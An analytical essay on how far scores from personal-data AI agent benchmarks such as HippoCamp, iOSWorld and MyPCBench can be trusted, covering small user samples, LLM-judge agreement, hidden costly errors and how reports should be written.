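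Field trials are more realistic, but they have real consequences. An early example is Stuff I've Seen, a Microsoft program that searched a person's mail, files and visited web pages in one place. Dumais, Cutrell and colleagues reported in 2003 that more than 230 employees had used it on their own computers. People used other search tools less after installing it, and dates and people's names were important clues for finding things. The researchers gave different groups different versions of the interface, so they could compare designs without anyone's files leaving their computer.

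A similar trial could randomly assign each of a user's requests to one of two agents and ask the user whether the result was right. With enough users, differences between their lives would even out. But users would miss errors they had no way of noticing. If an agent reports that it found no letter from the insurer, and the user has forgotten the letter exists, they will probably mark the answer correct.

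## What can a score say about an agent's competence with a given person?

ChatGPT Agent Mode scored 62.8% on HippoCamp's factual questions. Someone deciding whether to use it on their own laptop might conclude that it will get about 63% of their questions right. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955, for psychological tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly. Samuel Messick later argued that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score, not to the test itself. In this case, the conclusion needs four premises:

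1. The tasks are like the requests people really make.
2. The data is like real people's data.
3. The users in the test are like other users.
4. The grading is right.

If any one of the four premises fails, the conclusion may be wrong even if the other three hold. Invented and edited records weaken the second premise for every personal benchmark. The benchmarks differ more in how well they support the first, third and fourth.

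| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Users | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoCamp | Contributors and language models, with human screening | 3, merged from real people | GPT-4o |
| iOSWorld | A coding agent that read the apps' data | 1, invented | GPT-5.4 Mini |
| MyPCBench | Requests from a user forum | 1, from television | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| JARVIS-Bench (preferences) | A 100-question survey | 42 real people | The participants' own answers |

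### Are these the requests people make?

MyPCBench has the best claim to realistic requests, which came from the OpenClaw forum. Jang and colleagues dropped any that a simulated computer couldn't carry out, such as "call my mom", and any that needed an app they hadn't built. They also dropped near-duplicates, which makes sense for a test but removes information about how often people ask for each thing. If 300 people wanted help with the same chore, it would count once, the same as a request from one person.

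A user's mix of requests can change the score considerably. In the original results, GPT-5.5 met 73.6% of the criteria on tasks that call for one definite action, such as sending Pam $100, but only 32.5% on tasks that chain many steps across apps. Its overall rubric score was 54.1%, but it would score about 68% for someone whose requests are 80% single actions, 10% simple lookups and 10% long chains. Claude Opus 4.6 would rise only from 81.8% to about 84%, because it did nearly as well on long chains as on single actions. The gap between the two models would shrink from 28 points to 16.

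### How much can three users establish?

The 62.8% averages scores of 31.2% for Bei, 90.3% for Adam and 67.0% for Victoria. If these three were a random sample of users, the usual 95% interval for the average user would be:

mean ± t × s ÷ √n

Here n is the number of users and s is the standard deviation of their scores, which is 29.8 points. Dividing s by √3 gives a standard error of 17.2 points. With three values, the multiplier t is 4.30, so the interval is 62.8 ± 74, or from −11% to 137%. That range includes every possible score, so we can learn almost nothing about the average from three users whose scores vary this much.

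The published percentages imply that the system answered 67 of 215 factual questions correctly for Bei, 93 of 103 for Adam and 136 of 203 for Victoria, or 296 of 521 (56.8%) overall. Treating the questions as the sample gives a much narrower interval, about ±4 points. This interval estimates how much the result would change if the researchers had written different questions about the same three people, so it doesn't apply to a fourth person.

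Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty, because Yang and colleagues screened their contributors instead of picking users at random. No formula can use those three results to estimate how well an agent would work for people whose files the researchers would have rejected.

More questions about the same people would barely help. The squared standard error of the average is roughly B/n + W/(nm), where n is the number of users, m is the number of questions per user, B is the variance between users and W is the variance between questions about one user. HippoCamp's factual results give a B of about 876 and a W of about 1,745. The table shows what different designs would achieve with random samples of users who varied as much as these three.

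| Users | Questions per user | Total questions | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 174 | 522 | 17.2 | ±74 |
| 3 | 1,740 | 5,220 | 17.1 | ±74 |
| 30 | 17 | 510 | 5.7 | ±12 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.5 | ±7 |

Asking ten times as many questions does not narrow the interval, but spreading the original number over 30 users narrows it by more than four fifths. The exact figures are uncertain, since three users are also too few to measure how much users vary. Adding users would also take a lot of work, because each one needs a whole computer's worth of files and someone to check the answers.

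Even a precise average wouldn't tell one person what to expect. If users really differ by about 30 points, a new user's score could easily be 50 points from the average, even after 100 users have been tested. That user would learn more from the spread of scores, such as the share of users for whom the agent scored below 40%, and from the results for users with similar files. They would learn most by asking the agent 50 questions about their own files.

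Comparing two agents on the same users is easier, since a difficult collection tends to lower both scores. ChatGPT Agent Mode beat the terminal agent using GPT-5.2 by 1.4 points on Bei's factual questions, 31.1 on Adam's and 11.3 on Victoria's, so someone with files like Bei's might see no difference. The average lead is 14.6 points, with an interval of ±38. That interval is half as wide as the one for a single score, but still too wide to establish which agent would be better for most people.

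The profiling results have a different weakness, which is that they rest on only 20 questions per user. The system's scores of 35%, 55% and 55% match 7, 11 and 11 correct answers, or 29 of 60 (48.3%). That count is right, because adding the 296 correct factual answers gives 325 of 581 (55.9%), the overall accuracy Yang and colleagues report. The interval for 29 of 60 runs from about 36% to 61% if we treat the questions as the sample, and from about 20% to 77% if we treat the users as the sample. With 20 questions each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points between users, which is close to what the results show. There is therefore no good evidence that the system profiled Bei worse than the others. More questions per user would help here as well.

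iOSWorld and MyPCBench have one user each, so nobody can calculate how much their scores would vary between people. Jang and colleagues give an interval of ±8.3 points for Opus 4.6's 51.9% on iOSWorld, which they found by repeatedly resampling the tasks. It describes other tasks about Jordan Avery. They leave tests with more users to future work and have released the software for creating them.

JARVIS-Bench gives a much more precise average because it has 42 users. The confidence interval is about 0.3 standard deviations either way, compared with 2.5 for three users. But three quarters of the participants live in the United States, and Zhang and colleagues caution that preferences in food, leisure and social life may not generalise globally.

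### Does general ability predict personal performance?

The strongest objection is that personal benchmarks may be unnecessary. Better models tend to be better at most things, so a buyer could choose the model with the best general scores and expect it to handle personal data best too.

iOSWorld offers a fairly well-matched test, because the same six models attempted both ordinary tasks in one app and tasks that required learning Jordan's habits. The phone, step limit and judge were the same. When the models had the accessibility tree, their rankings on the two kinds of task were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. The tasks that span several apps, most of which don't require inferring a habit, put the six models in exactly the same order as the memory tasks did.

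Much of that agreement comes from the weak models, which did badly on everything. Ordinary tasks were a poorer guide to memory performance among the strong models, which are the ones people usually choose between. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both completed 22 of the 27 single-app tasks, but Opus completed 25 of the 46 memory tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 15. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Opus on the single-app tasks, 25 to 22, but lost on the memory tasks, 16 to 25. Opus led Sonnet by one task out of 60 on the multi-app tasks.

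The tie between Opus and GPT-5.4 might not be real, since 22 of 27 is compatible with a true success rate from about 63% to 92%. The memory tasks also involve 4.4 apps on average, so Opus may have scored higher on them because it handles long tasks better, not because it understands Jordan better. Both possibilities support the objection, because a longer and harder general test might have predicted the memory scores well.

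The interface also affected the ranking. Opus ranked first of the six on memory tasks when it had the tree, but fourth with screenshots alone, where Gemini 3 Flash led. A general score from one interface may therefore be a poor predictor of how well an assistant performs through another.

Results from separate benchmarks are also mixed. Four models took both MyPCBench and iOSWorld, and they ranked in the same order on both when they had the tree on iOSWorld. But in the Qwen team's results, Qwen-CUA beat Claude Opus 4.8 on the corrected OSWorld and lost to it on MyPCBench. Each comparison has only three or four models, so one change in rank greatly changes any correlation.

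JARVIS-Bench tests 54 models but doesn't compare their results with scores on a general benchmark. Larger models in the same release usually predicted preferences better. With all the information available, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 50.0%, 65.1% and 69.5%. Newer models were usually better, but Haiku 5.5 did much worse than Haiku 4.5, which scored 62.5%, and scores also fell across several successive versions of Opus. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, averaged 50.3% over the five levels of information, ahead of GPT-5 at 45.9%. No model family led on all four of the benchmark's tasks.

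General ability therefore predicts personal performance well enough to rule out weak models but not to choose between good ones. Testing the objection properly would require running 20 or more current models on both a hard general benchmark and several users' data, with the same tools and step limits.

Even a perfect correlation between models would leave out the differences between people, which a general benchmark can't measure because it has no users. ChatGPT Agent Mode's factual scores for Bei and Adam are 59 points apart, while the best and worst of HippoCamp's nine systems are 51 points apart on average. For these three users, scores depended about as much on whose files were being searched as on which agent was searching.

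### How reliable are LLM judges?

An LLM judge and a person can often agree by chance. If each passes 40% of runs at random, they will agree 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. The iOSWorld judge's 89% agreement with people on Opus 4.6's runs corresponds to a kappa of 0.77, which is substantial agreement by a common rule of thumb.

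The judge agreed with people less often on other agents' runs. Kappa was 0.49 on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. For both agents, the judge passed two fewer runs than people did. Jang and colleagues note that the samples are small and that the graders had less calibration than for the original set. Still, a judge that is stricter with some agents than with others can change a ranking, so checking the judge on one agent's runs isn't enough.

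Two tables in the iOSWorld paper conflict, so it is unclear whether the judge was too strict or too lenient with Opus. In one, the judge passed 39.1% of the runs and human graders passed 35.2%. The other lists six runs that the judge wrongly accepted and eight that it wrongly rejected, which would make its pass rate lower than the human graders' rate.

The choice of judge mattered more. Six models graded the same 128 Opus runs, and the pass rate ranged from 20.3% to 39.1%. The lowest rate came from the full GPT-5.4, which is larger than the GPT-5.4 Mini that the benchmark uses but wrongly rejected 27 runs and wrongly accepted one. Without the full GPT-5.4, the range was still 30.5% to 39.1%. A difference of eight points between two published scores could therefore come entirely from the use of different judges.

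Judges are also weakest at checking whether the agent reported the right answer, which matters most with personal data. The iOSWorld judge made no mistakes on 27 criteria about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but its verdicts differed from people's on 15.1% of 166 criteria about reported answers. People may also disagree with one another about such answers, so some of these differences may not be judge errors.

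A narrower question is easier to grade. In JARVIS-Bench, a judge decides only whether the model's reason for offering help matches the participant's own reason, and its agreement with the majority judgment of five people had a kappa of 0.91. MyPCBench relies on a check of its grading method done for Odysseys, an earlier benchmark of long web tasks by the same team.

Judges' errors matter more as agents improve. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95 of 100 tasks, and the judge catches every real failure but also rejects 10% of the successes. The judge will report 14 or 15 failures, only five of them real. A better agent could get almost the same score, and developers who studied the failures would spend most of their time on the judge's mistakes.

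### What a pass rate hides

A pass rate gives every failure the same weight, however much it harms the user. Suppose Agent A succeeds at 90% of 1,000 requests, and each failure wastes two minutes of its user's time. Agent B succeeds at 95%, but ten of its 50 failures each send $200 to the wrong person, and the other 40 waste two minutes each. Agent B has the better score and saves its user about two hours, but most people would prefer Agent A because Agent B puts $2,000 at risk.

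Partial credit can make this worse. In one MyPCBench task, the agent must check that Pam Beesly is in Michael's contacts, send her $100 and add a memo. If the contact check, the recipient, the amount and the memo were each worth a quarter of the marks, an agent that paid the wrong Pam would score 75%, while one that checked the contacts, found two Pams and stopped to ask would score 25%.

The iOSWorld ethics statement lists messages to the wrong contact, unintended purchases and leaks between apps as harms that a well-meaning agent could cause. It recommends that agents ask for confirmation before any action the user can't undo. But iOSWorld has no simulated user to give that confirmation. In one failed run, GPT-5.4 correctly reported a ride's fare and arrival time, then stopped at the final "Request" button. The benchmark counts this as stopping too early. The agent may have thought it had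 finished, but one that paused out of caution would have failed in the same way.

Jang and colleagues sort the 422 failures of five models with the tree by how each run ended. In 51% the agent used all its steps, in 26% it gave up with much of the task undone, and in 23% it stopped when the task was nearly complete. These categories help a developer decide what to fix, but they don't show whether the agent left things as it found them or had already sent a message to the wrong person.

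Benchmarks of this size could easily miss rare and expensive errors. If an agent makes no wrong payments in n tries, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Thirty payments without a mistake are therefore compatible with an error rate of 10%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 payments without a mistake. Simulated accounts suit this kind of test because they allow the same kind of payment to be repeated with many names and amounts, without using real money.

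Discretion needs separate tests too, because a model that is good at finding facts may be bad at deciding whom to tell. In Zhang and Ma's MemArena, assistants often kept a secret only because their memory systems couldn't find it, so a leak rate should be reported with how often the assistant could retrieve the secret.

Suppose one assistant finds a secret in 10% of conversations and reveals it in half of those, so it leaks the secret in 5% of all conversations. Another finds it in 80% and reveals it in a quarter of those, so it leaks in 20%. The second is more discreet when it knows the secret, yet it leaks four times as often. A user would want to know both the overall leak rate and how often the assistant reveals a secret it has found. The test should also include requests where sharing is right, such as sending the owner's test results to their doctor, because otherwise an assistant could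 get a perfect score by never sharing anything.

Ding and colleagues similarly argue that a system with perfect recall can still be unsafe if nothing limits what its stored records may authorise, or if nobody can trace and undo the effects of a bad record. For example, an assistant might correctly remember a card number that its owner gave it for one purchase, then use it for another. The 435 works they survey focus more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling, correcting or deleting it. Ding and colleagues propose a test that scores how an agent changes its stored records and recovers from mistakes, as well as whether its answers are right, but have so far tried it only in a pilot.

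### What a benchmark report should state

Most of these problems would do less harm if reports contained a few more facts. A report on a personal benchmark should include:

- **Requests:** where they came from, which ones the researchers dropped, and the score for each kind, so that readers can apply their own mix.
- **Users:** how many there are, how the researchers chose them, what they changed in the data, and each user's score. Any interval meant to cover other people should come from resampling users, not questions.
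- **Set-up:** the model's version, its tools, the step limit, the number of tries and whether it could ask the user questions. It should also give the score without the personal data.
- **Grading:** which judge the researchers used, how often it agreed with people for each agent tested, and how often it was too strict or too lenient. Publishing the runs would let others grade them again.
- **Harm:** the number of wrong payments, misdirected messages and leaks, along with the number of chances the agent had to make each mistake.

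The HippoCamp leaderboard ranks systems by the average of their profiling and factual scores, which is about 56% for ChatGPT Agent Mode. Listing the results for each user would be more informative. The agent answered 67 of 215 factual questions correctly for a student with many photos and videos, 93 of 103 for a lawyer, and 136 of 203 for a financial analyst. On the profiling questions, it got 7 of 20 right for the student and 11 of 20 for each of the other two. The entry would also need to include the caveat that these three users were merged from selected volunteers' files, so the results don't provide an estimate for other people.
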